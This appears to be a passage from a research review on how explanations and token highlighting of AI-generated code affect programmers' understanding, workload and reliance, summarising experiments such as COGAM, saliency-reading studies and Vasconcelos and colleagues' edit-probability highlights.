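A shorter explanation usually leaves something out, so it may be easier to read but less useful. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measured this trade-off with charts that explained a model of house prices.

The simplest chart had one bar for each feature, showing how much the price changed per unit of that feature. The most detailed chart had a curve for each feature, which could show, for instance, that a feature raises the price up to a point and then lowers it. COGAM, the proposed method, keeps a few informative curves, shows other features as bars and drops the rest.

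To decide how much to simplify, they needed to measure cognitive load, so they split each curve into "visual chunks" wherever it changed direction and counted the chunks and bars. They then timed 305 people memorising different charts. The counts, together with each person's age and accuracy of recall, explained about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time. Each chunk of a curve added less time than a straight line on its own graph, possibly because people take in several chunks at once. The number of pieces on a screen is therefore only a rough guide to the effort of reading it, and the same may be true of the number of coloured tokens.

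In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one kind of chart. Those with bars or the mixture read their charts faster than those with curves, and were better at reproducing them from memory. Everyone then got their charts back and answered what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if a feature rose from one value to another. But on these questions, people with curves were the most accurate, followed by those with the mixture and then those with bars.

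Abdul and colleagues conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. The memory results support this, but the what-if results don't. The what-if test is probably more relevant to programmers, because they don't need to memorise an explanation that can stay on the screen, but they do need to work out what would happen if an input or a line of code were different.

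The comments help explain why the bars did so badly. One participant complained that the multipliers left them "doing a large portion of the math". The chart was simpler because readers had to do some of the work themselves. A line score could have the same drawback. A score of 0.67 for the first line of `readFile` is quicker to read than five token scores, but the programmer then has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with the line.

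Participants' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the charts, although their reading times did. The average rating was 5.77 out of 7, so the task may have been demanding enough to hide any difference. As with the chatbot experiment, a questionnaire alone would not have detected the difference in reading times. Of the 1,858 people who started the survey, only those who passed a test of chart reading could continue, so the participants were unusually good at this skill.

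### The harm of oversimplifying

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found more direct evidence that an explanation can be too simple. They built a music recommender and gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight songs each, with paper sheets explaining the choices. The sheets differed in soundness (how truthful each part of an explanation is) and completeness (how much of the system the explanation covers).

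The recommender chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions about a song. The most sound sheets showed several of these trees. The least sound ones replaced them with a single question about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete set added an overview of the whole process and more information about the listeners with similar taste whose favourites the recommender had used.

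Three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender came from people given the soundest and most complete explanations, while most people given a medium version scored near the bottom. Each score was the number of correct statements a person made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium version to work best.

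People who saw the real decision trees but no overview, a sound but incomplete explanation, had some of the worst scores. The two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. People who got the overview and the one-question explanation, which was complete but not sound, understood the process fairly well and thought the effort was worthwhile, but they trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the sheet "keeps going back" to loudness.

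These results are suggestive at best, because each version had only four or five readers. The score also somewhat favours long explanations, because people who read more facts about the recommender can say more correct things about it. Participants had up to two hours, whereas a programmer may spend a few seconds on a completion.

Still, the distinction between soundness and completeness is useful for code. A line score that averages the token scores is sound because it accurately reports their average, but it is less complete because it hides low scores like the one on the bracket in `readFile`. A token-level display that doesn't explain what the scores mean is like the decision trees without the overview. Its numbers are accurate, but a reader who doesn't know that good names often get low probabilities will draw the wrong conclusion. A sentence of explanation might help this reader more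 than removing tokens would.

More recent experiments also suggest that people can want more detail even when it takes effort. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people shorter or longer descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. The longer ones increased cognitive load, but participants preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. Anik and Bunt also tried progressive disclosure, which shows a summary first and reveals more on request. Participants felt they were learning more, but it did not effectively reduce their load. This weakens the case for a popular compromise in which a tool shows line scores and reveals the token scores when the programmer clicks, although a description of training data is very different from a row of scores.

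More detail can make people rely too much on software. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision-support software, in which Bussone and colleagues found that overly detailed explanations increased both trust and overreliance. Short or missing explanations prevented overreliance but reduced trust. A developer who likes a detailed display may also accept more wrong code because of it, so developers' preferences can't settle whether the detail helps.

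An explanation does not always increase load. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment in which 213 people worked on a task with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings with few trials. People rated the task as less mentally demanding with an explanation than without one, though their overall NASA-TLX scores did not change significantly. Scores were also about the same for the three explanation formats. An explanation takes effort to read, but it can save more effort than it takes if it makes the task easier. A token-level display could do this if it led programmers quickly to a bug, but a display that mostly marks harmless names would only add to their work.

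### Removing details and grouping them

A tool can simplify a token-level display by removing most of the marks or by merging them into larger units. The experiments described so far do not separate these two methods well, but *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) compares them directly. The explanations came from answer set programming, a way of solving problems by writing them as logical rules. The researchers either deleted the details that made no difference to the answer or clustered them together.

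Clustering improved people's understanding, while removal reduced their cognitive effort but did not significantly improve accuracy. Removal therefore had the benefit usually claimed for grouping tokens, which is that it reduces overload. If this also holds for code, a tool that merges tokens into names or lines might help programmers understand the explanation without making it much easier to read, while one that hides most of the scores would make it easier to read without helping them understand it much better.

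The comparison is limited because the researchers could use formal logic to establish which details were irrelevant before they removed or clustered them. Nobody can do this reliably for token scores, so a tool may merge or hide a score that the programmer needs.

### The expertise reversal effect

Research on teaching also suggests that one level of detail doesn't suit everyone. In 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller studied trainees learning to read electrical circuit diagrams. Beginners learned more when the diagrams included written explanations, while more experienced trainees learned more from the diagrams alone. Kalyuga and his colleagues later found similar reversals with other kinds of help, such as worked examples, and called the pattern the expertise reversal effect.

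Cognitive load theory offers an explanation for why adding text to a circuit diagram can help beginners but hinder experts. Beginners haven't yet learned to group the parts of a circuit into familiar units, so the text supplies connections they would otherwise have to work out. Experts already know these connections, but they read the text anyway because it is hard to ignore when it is part of the diagram. They then have to match it with what they know, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

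The expertise reversal effect suggests that whether experts can cope with more detail than beginners depends on whether the detail is new to them. An experienced Python programmer gains nothing from a note explaining that `with open(path) as f:` opens a file and closes it afterwards, and may be slowed down by reading it. A beginner may need that note to understand a later warning about text encodings. But the model's probability for the closing bracket is new to both, so the effect is no reason to hide it from the expert in particular.

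Expertise in programming is also different from expertise in language models. A senior developer who has never seen a token probability may at first need a note on how to read the scores, but after a few weeks the note becomes a distraction. The theory therefore suggests that a tool should help users interpret the scores and gradually remove that help as they gain experience. It is much less useful for deciding whether to show scores for tokens or for lines.

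The apartment experiments partly fit this account. Laypeople did worse when shown a formula describing the model, and better when given a warning about what to look for in the apartment. But those experiments did not include experts, so they can't show whether the effect reverses with expertise. The original research also measured how much people learned, whereas a programmer checking a completion mostly wants to know whether it works.

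If the effect makes beginner programmers do better with one display and experts with the other, a study that mixes the two groups could find no average difference between token scores and line scores, even though the choice matters a great deal to each group.

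## How highlighted words and tokens are misread

A short, clear explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief. This problem is separate from overload, and grouping tokens into larger units may not solve it. A programmer who sees only three coloured tokens has little to read, but may still assume that the model used the words a sensible person would have used. Most experiments on such mistakes were done outside programming, with people who read reviews, solved mazes or inspected a model that predicts incomes.

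### Long words look more important

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Red shading indicated how much each word had supposedly mattered to a model that judged whether a review was positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word was to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random for each participant, so they could separate the effect of a shade from the effect of the word under it.

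The shade of the highlight had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. The rise probably comes from longer words having a larger coloured background. Words in long sentences got lower ratings and words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ones, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

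A second experiment, in German and with a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word and sentence length. Capital letters also raised the ratings. A third experiment used real attributions instead of random shades and again found an effect of word length, but not of sentence length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) also reports the word-length effect for passages from Wikipedia, and finds that people's rating of a word depends partly on the words next to it.

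These participants were laypeople reading ordinary prose, and nobody tested whether the distortions changed a decision. If programmers read code in the same way, they would underrate highlighted punctuation most. The useful warning in the `readFile` example is on a closing bracket, which has a tiny coloured area and which programmers are used to skipping. Merging `read` and `File` could make this worse, because the harmless name would become one large patch of colour, and its eight letters are about the length that got the highest ratings.

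Schuff and colleagues also replaced the shading with small bars of equal width, one for each word. The effect of word length disappeared, but people still judged a word by how its score ranked within the sentence. Another remedy, adjusting the colours to compensate for the expected errors, removed a gradual drift in the ratings over the session but replaced one distortion from word length with another.

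### Highlights that persuade

Misjudging a word's importance does little harm unless it leads to a bad decision. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, measured the decisions of 1,626 people on three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because otherwise participants could have done well just by copying it.

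Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases. Some highlights came from LIME, which estimates each word's importance by removing words and recording how the model's output changes, and others came from one of the researchers. For the logic questions, the explanation was a sentence or two of argument written by a researcher. Bansal and colleagues put the highlights in the text itself so readers wouldn't have to match a separate chart to the words. The bars that removed the word-length effect might require that extra effort.

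On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Persuasion explains this pattern better than overload, since a confused reader should do worse in both cases. The book reviews were an exception: highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot, so participants may have learned to trust it less.

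A confidence score is the least detailed kind of explanation, a single number for the whole output, so this experiment partly tests whether finer detail helps. Adding word-level highlights to the score brought no benefit on average. But Bansal and colleagues had first calibrated the confidence scores for the reviews, which is much harder to do for generated code. A single number might therefore be less useful to programmers than it was to these participants.

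Highlights that mark evidence for only one answer can persuade readers that it is correct. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive and highlights only the praise, a reader may stop before reaching the complaint. Some programmers make a similar mistake when they assume that unhighlighted code is correct. Bansal and colleagues tested marking the evidence for both answers. In a pilot study, this helped when the AI was wrong but not when it was right. In the main experiments, it made no significant difference to overall accuracy.

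Attributions for code are usually one-sided too. In the sleep example, where `60` should have been `3600`, highlights on `hours` and `*` leave out the call to the sleep function, which is the evidence for the right number.

### Data scientists and attribution charts

Data scientists also make such mistakes, despite their training. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts explaining it. Some got charts from SHAP, a popular software package that estimates Shapley values. Others got charts of a generalised additive model, a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

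The researchers had planted six problems in the data. For example, they had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. The charts then showed a suspicious spike at 38, but only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

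Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half of them saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. They also reported about the same workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, so a study that measured only cognitive load would have missed the problem.

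Load was still a factor. People who used SHAP reported a higher workload than those who used the simpler model, and they read its charts less accurately. But only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the charts for single predictions, and more than half misunderstood it completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. A programmer who reads a generation probability as the chance that a token is correct makes a similar mistake, and would make it with line scores too.

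Experience helped somewhat, as people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

In a later controlled experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that practitioners with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. They attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If so, the tools made people feel they could stop looking, rather than wearing them out.

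### The cost of checking

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people accept wrong answers partly by choice. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, though not necessarily consciously, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking sufficiently easier.

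The account can be simplified to one inequality, which is not in the paper. Let $q$ be the chance that the code is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would catch the error, $L$ the cost of missing it and $c$ the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

$$q \, d \, L > c$$

Suppose that one completion in ten is wrong, a missed error wastes an hour, and a careful reading catches 80% of errors. Reading each completion carefully then saves an average of 4.8 minutes. If the reading takes six minutes, a rational programmer skips it. An explanation that cuts the reading to two minutes, without reducing the share of errors caught, makes it worthwhile.

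A misleading explanation lowers both $c$ and $d$. If the two-minute check catches only 20% of errors, it is worth just 1.2 minutes, and the programmer would be better off skipping it. But programmers rarely know $d$, so they may do the quick check, find nothing and feel safe.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route as a coloured line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

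On small and medium mazes, the line showing the route didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer. Solving a maze that size alone is slow, but following a line until it hits a wall is fairly quick. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same kind of route but were much harder to follow, and they were no better than no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

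The result for written directions supports one argument against token-level explanations, which is that a long list of small steps can be too much work to use even when it contains everything a reader needs.

The account may also explain why the highlights in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues didn't help. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were easy to judge without an explanation, while the arguments for the logic questions took too much effort to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing those results. It also explains a lack of benefit better than harm. If people ignored explanations that were hard to check, they should have accepted wrong answers about as often as before, not more often.

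A more important difference between mazes and code is that the coloured line showed the whole route, so it always exposed the mistake, whereas attribution highlights give only part of the reason for an output. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to these highlights. In the sleep example, the highlights on `hours` and `*` are quick to read, but they don't show the error as a line through a wall does. A closer equivalent would be to show that an input of one hour makes the program sleep for 60 seconds, which any programmer would see is wrong.

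### Do models weigh the tokens that programmers look at?

People tend to read highlights as if a person had made them. This would do less harm if code models relied on the same tokens as programmers. Several groups have tested whether they do, with conflicting results.

In *Thinking Like a Developer?*, a talk on work with Matteo Paltenghi, Pradel (2023) describes an experiment in which 91 people chose names for Java methods (functions that belong to a class). The code stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which tokens each person looked at. The researchers compared these records with the attention of two small neural networks doing the same task. Each network had regular attention for processing the code and copy attention for picking words from the code to reuse in the name.

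The table gives the correlations between people's and models' rankings of the tokens, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relationship and −1 is the reverse order.

| Model and type of attention | All methods | Methods the model named fairly accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
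| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

How closely a model's attention matches people's depends heavily on which attention weights a researcher picks. Copy attention probably matches better because people also look for words to reuse. Agreement was higher where the models did well, but this doesn't show that attending like a person made them accurate. Agreement and accuracy could both be high when a method contains an obvious word for its name, since both people and models would find it.

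*Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (2023) reports moderate correlations, 0.35 and 0.44, between developers' attention to code and that of two repair models during bug fixing. Despite this agreement, only 2 of the 80 fixes that each model ranked among its top five were plausible, according to Pradel, while developers succeeded in 68 of 98 attempts.

In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024; not the group behind *TokDrift*) used larger models and better measurements of people. They had eye-tracking records of 27 programmers reading Java methods and writing a short summary of each. For 68 of these methods, they compared SHAP scores for six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, with how often and how long the programmers looked at each part of the code.

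There was no significant relationship overall between where programmers looked and which parts of the code the models relied on. For any pairing of a model with a measure of where programmers looked, at most 22% of the methods showed a significant correlation. Some of these correlations were positive and others negative, and most were near 0.5 or −0.5. The models were much more similar to each other, with significant correlations on 85% of the methods. Compared with programmers, they relied more on comments, return values and literals (values written directly into the code), and less on calls to other methods.

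Closer agreement with programmers wasn't associated with better summaries either, but this test was weak because it used a small sample, limited to the cases where the correlation was significant.

Li and colleagues may have lowered the agreement between people and models by giving each name the average of its tokens' scores. If the name `getUserDetails` has a total influence of 0.6 and the tokenizer splits it into three tokens with equal scores, its average is 0.2, which puts it below an unsplit keyword with 0.3. Programmers probably look longer at the name than at the keyword. Adding the scores instead would rank the name above the keyword, so the apparent disagreement may partly depend on how researchers combine token scores.

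In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked two experienced programmers to mark the words they considered essential in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks. The programmers marked about 7 of the 30 words in a typical description. The researchers then used twelve methods to estimate which words in the descriptions mattered to six models, and found a consistent mismatch with the words the programmers had marked.

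In Kou and colleagues' detailed results, agreement with programmers was also a poor guide to a model's ability. One method replaces each word in turn and measures how much the generated code changes. Using the top ten words from this method, CodeParrot agreed best with the programmers but solved under 4% of the tasks, while GPT-4 agreed least and solved 67%. With SHAP scores, GPT-4 agreed best, though only slightly.

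A model's attention can still help predict where programmers look. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi and Pandita (2022) had developers and models answer the same questions about code. After some processing, a model's attention predicted with 47% accuracy which line a developer would look at next. That figure comes from the best of several processing methods, and predicting a line is easier than predicting a token. All the models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

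### When a mismatch matters

Suppose that a programmer asks a model to summarise this code:

```python
# wait for the given number of hours
delay = hours * 60
time.sleep(delay)
```

The model answers that the code waits for the given number of hours. The attributions mark the comment, whereas a careful programmer would look at `* 60`. This mismatch is useful because it suggests that the model repeated the comment without working out what the code does. Li and colleagues' finding that models rely more on comments than programmers do makes this failure plausible. In the paper version of *Thinking Like a Developer?*, Paltenghi and Pradel describe the danger as deploying models that are "right for the wrong reason". If the code had 3600 instead of 60, the same summary would be correct, but the model might still have only repeated the comment.

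Other evidence suggests that ignoring what programmers look at can be a weakness. In *Towards Modeling Human Attention from Eye Movements for Neural Source Code Summarization*, Bansal, Sharif and McMillan (2023) trained a model to predict which words programmers look at. Adding its predictions to a system that summarises code improved the summaries.

A mismatch between the tokens a model highlights and the code programmers look at can have harmless causes. The attribution may be unfaithful, perhaps because SHAP tests the model on code with pieces missing. Eye-tracking may be a poor guide to what programmers rely on, since people also look longer at things that puzzle them. Or the model and the programmer may both be using good evidence, as when an experienced programmer recognises a familiar loop at a glance and the model gets the same information from the return value. A programmer who distrusts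 the output because the highlights look odd may then reject correct work.

The highlights alone don't distinguish these cases. A programmer could delete the comment and ask for a new summary. If the new summary still describes a wait of hours, the comment wasn't the only cause of the error. If it now describes a wait of 60 seconds per hour, the comment caused the error. This test takes extra time, and it only works when the programmer has already noticed something odd.

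When the highlighted tokens match the ones a developer would choose, as with `hours` and `*` in the sleep example, the developer has no such reason to investigate, even if the code is wrong. For the same reason, overlap between CodeQ's rationales and the ones people choose can't establish that the rationales are faithful or that the outputs are correct.

Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect programs and could explain 27% of the errors by patterns in the model's attention to words. They also asked 22 students to rate three kinds of highlights, partly by how well they matched the students' own attention. The students often preferred the SHAP highlights, but the ratings didn't measure whether any of the highlights helped them find a bug.

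## Programmers working with highlighted uncertain tokens

Researchers asked programmers what they would want from highlighting of uncertain code before anyone had tested whether it helps. *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company, mostly software engineers, researchers and data scientists. Participants imagined a programmer called Alex who used an AI model to translate code, complete it or write it from a description.

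They first wrote down questions that Alex might ask. The most common were about what the model could take as input and what it could produce. Questions about why it had written a particular piece of code, which attributions are meant to answer, were the seventh most common of eleven categories.

The researchers then showed them mock-ups of possible features. One used a wavy underline to mark each line of code in which the model had low confidence. Participants thought this would direct their attention to doubtful code, but they also wanted to see the alternatives the model had considered and why it was uncertain. Some wanted more levels of confidence, such as green, yellow and red zones, but didn't want smaller units of code marked. Another mock-up let a programmer select part of the output and see which earlier tokens had influenced it. One participant preferred to select a line, and another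 wanted to select the whole function with a click.

Participants were giving opinions about imaginary tools, in workshops that lasted about an hour. In the translation workshops, the facilitator also pointed out the bug in the code, so participants never tested whether an underline would have led them to it.

### Two ways to choose which tokens to highlight

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested highlights on programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, a separate study from the maze experiments. OpenAI's website for trying out its models could already highlight tokens by generation probability, but the researchers knew of no experiment on whether this helped.

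They recruited 30 employees of a US technology company, half of whom had used Python for more than five years. Each participant had three short Python tasks and started every task from a flawed completion by Codex:

- **Ugly Number:** check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. The logic was mostly right, but much of the code was in the syntax of Ruby, another programming language.
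- **Base 7:** convert a number to base 7. The code added an extra 0 to every answer.
- **Most Common Word:** find the most frequent word in a text, ignoring a list of banned words. The code used the type `List` without importing it and misused a function called `fromkeys`.

Each person did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens with the lowest generation probability, and one with highlights on those with the highest edit probability. The code for a given task was always the same. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which display went with which task.

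Edit probability is the estimated chance that a programmer will change or delete a token. The researchers preferred it in principle because a token can have a low generation probability without being wrong, as with the name `delay` in the sleep example. To estimate it, they paid nine other programmers to correct the same completions, with six working on each one. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. If at least four of them did so, the researchers highlighted the token.

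This "edit model" is a count, and it works only for these completions. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. The experiment therefore tested a best case, in which the tool already has data on where programmers make changes. The researchers chose this case to find out whether such highlights were useful before anyone built a general model.

Even in this best case, the estimates were too high. At least two thirds of the first group had edited each highlighted token, but participants who saw no highlights edited these tokens only 46.5% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the small sample behind each estimate and perhaps to the time limit in the main experiment.

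The researchers also matched the amount of highlighting by setting the generation probability threshold at 0.694, which highlighted 205 characters across the three tasks, compared with 203 for the edit model. The comparison therefore mainly tests which tokens to mark. Both displays marked tokens, so the experiment didn't test whether marking lines would work better.

The amounts of highlighting matched only in total, however. Most of the edit model's highlights were in Ugly Number. It marked only the extra 0 in Base 7 and only the two errors in Most Common Word. The generation-probability highlights appeared in all three programs, often on correct code such as `if`, `else` and `return`. In Base 7 and Most Common Word, the edit model's highlights were both better placed and far fewer, and either difference could have helped the programmers.

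### Speed, accuracy and edits

The table gives the average results. The NASA-TLX score combines five of the questionnaire's six scales, leaving out physical demand.

| Measure | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | Between the two kinds of highlights |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | None |
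| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | Between the edit model and no highlights |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | None |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 | Between the two kinds of highlights |

People were about a minute faster with the edit model's highlights than with generation-probability highlights, and 40 seconds faster than with no highlights, though the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Generation-probability highlights were not significantly better than no highlights on any of these measures.

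The ten-minute limit makes the times harder to interpret. It cut off 70% of people with no highlights, 70% with generation-probability highlights and 44% with the edit model's highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the limit hid part of the edit model's advantage over generation probability. The averages imply that people who submitted in time took about 7.6 minutes without highlights and 7.5 with the edit model's. The edit model's time advantage over no highlights therefore came almost entirely from more people submitting before the limit.

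Some code submitted in time was wrong. Among people who submitted Ugly Number in time, those without highlights passed all the tests, while those with the edit model's highlights passed half on average. These groups were very small, since at most 11 people did this task with any one display. Among all participants, including those who didn't submit in time, people with the edit model's highlights passed the largest share of tests on all three tasks, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

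Some of the benefit may also have come from highlighting errors that an ordinary code editor would usually catch, such as Ruby syntax in a Python program. One participant found the edit model's highlights especially useful because the study's editor gave poor feedback about errors. Codex's completions date from June 2022, and current models would rarely answer a Python question in Ruby. The mistakes these models still make are probably harder to spot, both for programmers and for a model that learns from programmers' edits.

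The researchers also recorded which tokens "survived", meaning that the participant left them unchanged. By comparing the same tokens with and without highlights, they could separate the effect of the highlight from the effect of the token beneath it:

| Tokens | Survival with highlights | Survival of the same tokens without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Low generation probability | 73.9% | 76.8% |
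| High edit probability | 35.3% | 53.5% |

Highlighting the tokens chosen by the edit model made people about 18 percentage points more likely to edit them, but highlighting other tokens made little difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a highlight changes what programmers do only if it marks something they might want to change. If so, programmers don't simply follow the colours, which is reassuring given the experiments in which highlights led readers to accept wrong answers.

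Highlights could still do harm by drawing attention away from the rest of the code, but people seem to have edited the unmarked code about as often as they would have without highlights. Of the tokens that the edit model left unmarked, 87.1% survived, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. The second figure includes tokens that the edit model would have marked, and excluding them raises it to about 87%, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

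Base 7 was a harder test of this, because deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass the tests but left the program wrong in one special case. Three of the nine people with the edit model's highlights submitted code with this flaw, as did three of the ten with the other highlights and two of the eleven with none. Those with the edit model's highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for the other highlights and 7.5 for none. This might be a sign of overreliance, but eight people are too few to tell.

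### Workload

Programmers' workload was slightly lower with both kinds of token-level highlights than without them, though not significantly. If the highlights overloaded programmers, it should have been higher. This result tests the claim by Khati and colleagues more directly than the apartment experiments do, and it doesn't support the claim. But both displays marked only some of the tokens, so the result doesn't apply to a display that shades every token, like the one imagined for `readFile`.

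The questionnaire may also have measured whether people finished in time. People who ran out of time reported an average workload of 53.4, while those who finished reported 35.6. If workload depended only on finishing, the averages would have been about 48 for the first two displays and 43 for the edit model, close to the actual results. The edit model's lower score may therefore only reflect that more people finished with it. Two of the five scales, on feeling rushed and on success, depend directly on whether someone finishes within a time limit.

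Some participants complained about the number of highlights. One remembered the generation-probability display as having a highlight every two or three lines and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". Highlights that programmers ignore add little to their workload but don't help them either.

### Reactions to other designs

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants pictures of other designs and asked for their opinions. Most disliked a single score for the whole completion because it wouldn't help them find the error. One participant saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another said they would probably throw away the code if the score was low.

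The programmers preferred highlights on tokens but worried about having too many. One said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me." Some suggested a compromise: scoring lines, or blocks of code that each do a specific task. Familiarity may have influenced their preferences, because they had just spent up to 20 minutes with token highlights and none of them had tried line or block scores, or the single score.

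Almost all participants rejected the idea of seeing a token's exact probability when they pointed at it. They found such numbers hard to interpret and didn't want to spend time on them. Several liked the idea of darker and lighter shades, which would show them where to look first in a long program.

The programmers also rejected a list of alternative tokens, although people in the workshops by Sun and colleagues had asked for alternatives. Retyping one token is often quicker than choosing from a list. The programmers thought alternatives would be more useful for a whole line or block, where there is more to retype. They disliked highlights that updated as the code changed, but some wanted a slider to control how many appeared.

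Many participants asked for explanations of the highlights. Even with the edit model, one participant didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. Less experienced Python programmers had more trouble with this. Another participant pointed out that one wrong token could make everything after it wrong, so a highlighted token doesn't necessarily show how much code needs to change. An explanation might therefore have to cover more code than the highlight does.

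Several participants assumed that unmarked code was correct. This is a natural assumption, since spelling checkers work the same way, but it is dangerous when code is missing. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a note in the margin where something may be missing. Such a note would have worked for the missing text encoding in `readFile`, but the tool would first have to detect the omission.

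### Edit models for new code

An edit model for everyday use needs far more data than nine people can provide. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose using the records that tools such as Copilot keep of how people edit completions. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues have since collected such records for *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), with about 53,600 pairs of code snippets, before and after editing, from 1,141 developers who used AI completions in their own work.

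Such a model would be hard to train. In the records, developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. When someone deletes a whole function, every token in it counts as edited, including the correct ones. A model trained on these deletions might learn which completions people discard, but not which tokens are wrong.

Liang and colleagues also classified the edits. Most (56%) changed what the code did, sometimes by adding new methods, which highlights on existing tokens cannot show. Another 10% adapted the code to the developer's needs, for example by renaming variables. An edit model trained on these edits would again highlight harmless names, this time because people often change them.

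Another problem is that edits reveal only the mistakes people notice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. If most programmers overlook the `60` in the sleep example, the model will learn to treat it as safe.

Liang and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the final code from a completion and the developer's first edit to it. They didn't train a model to highlight tokens. On 15 problems written for the test, the best model scored 0.71 out of 1. The strongest general-purpose models often undid the developer's edit, and they changed an average of 3.5 lines that should have stayed the same. Predicting where an edit will occur may be easier than predicting the final code, but a highlighting tool would have to predict the location without seeing the first edit.

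Gros and Devanbu avoid some of these problems by training their probes on small repairs instead of developers' edits. The probes worked better for lines than for tokens. On GPT-4o's code, the skill scores for lines were 0.19 and 0.22, about 0.05 higher than for tokens. On GitHub projects missing from the training data, the best score for lines was 0.08, which is above the weather service's minimum for a good forecast, but no token score reached that minimum.

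The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because a line counts as wrong if any token in it is wrong. Still, the best unit for a prediction may be larger than the one programmers prefer to see. Gros and Devanbu cite the highlighting experiment as evidence that developers would benefit from their scores. But that experiment used a nearly ideal edit model, and theirs is much less accurate on unfamiliar projects.

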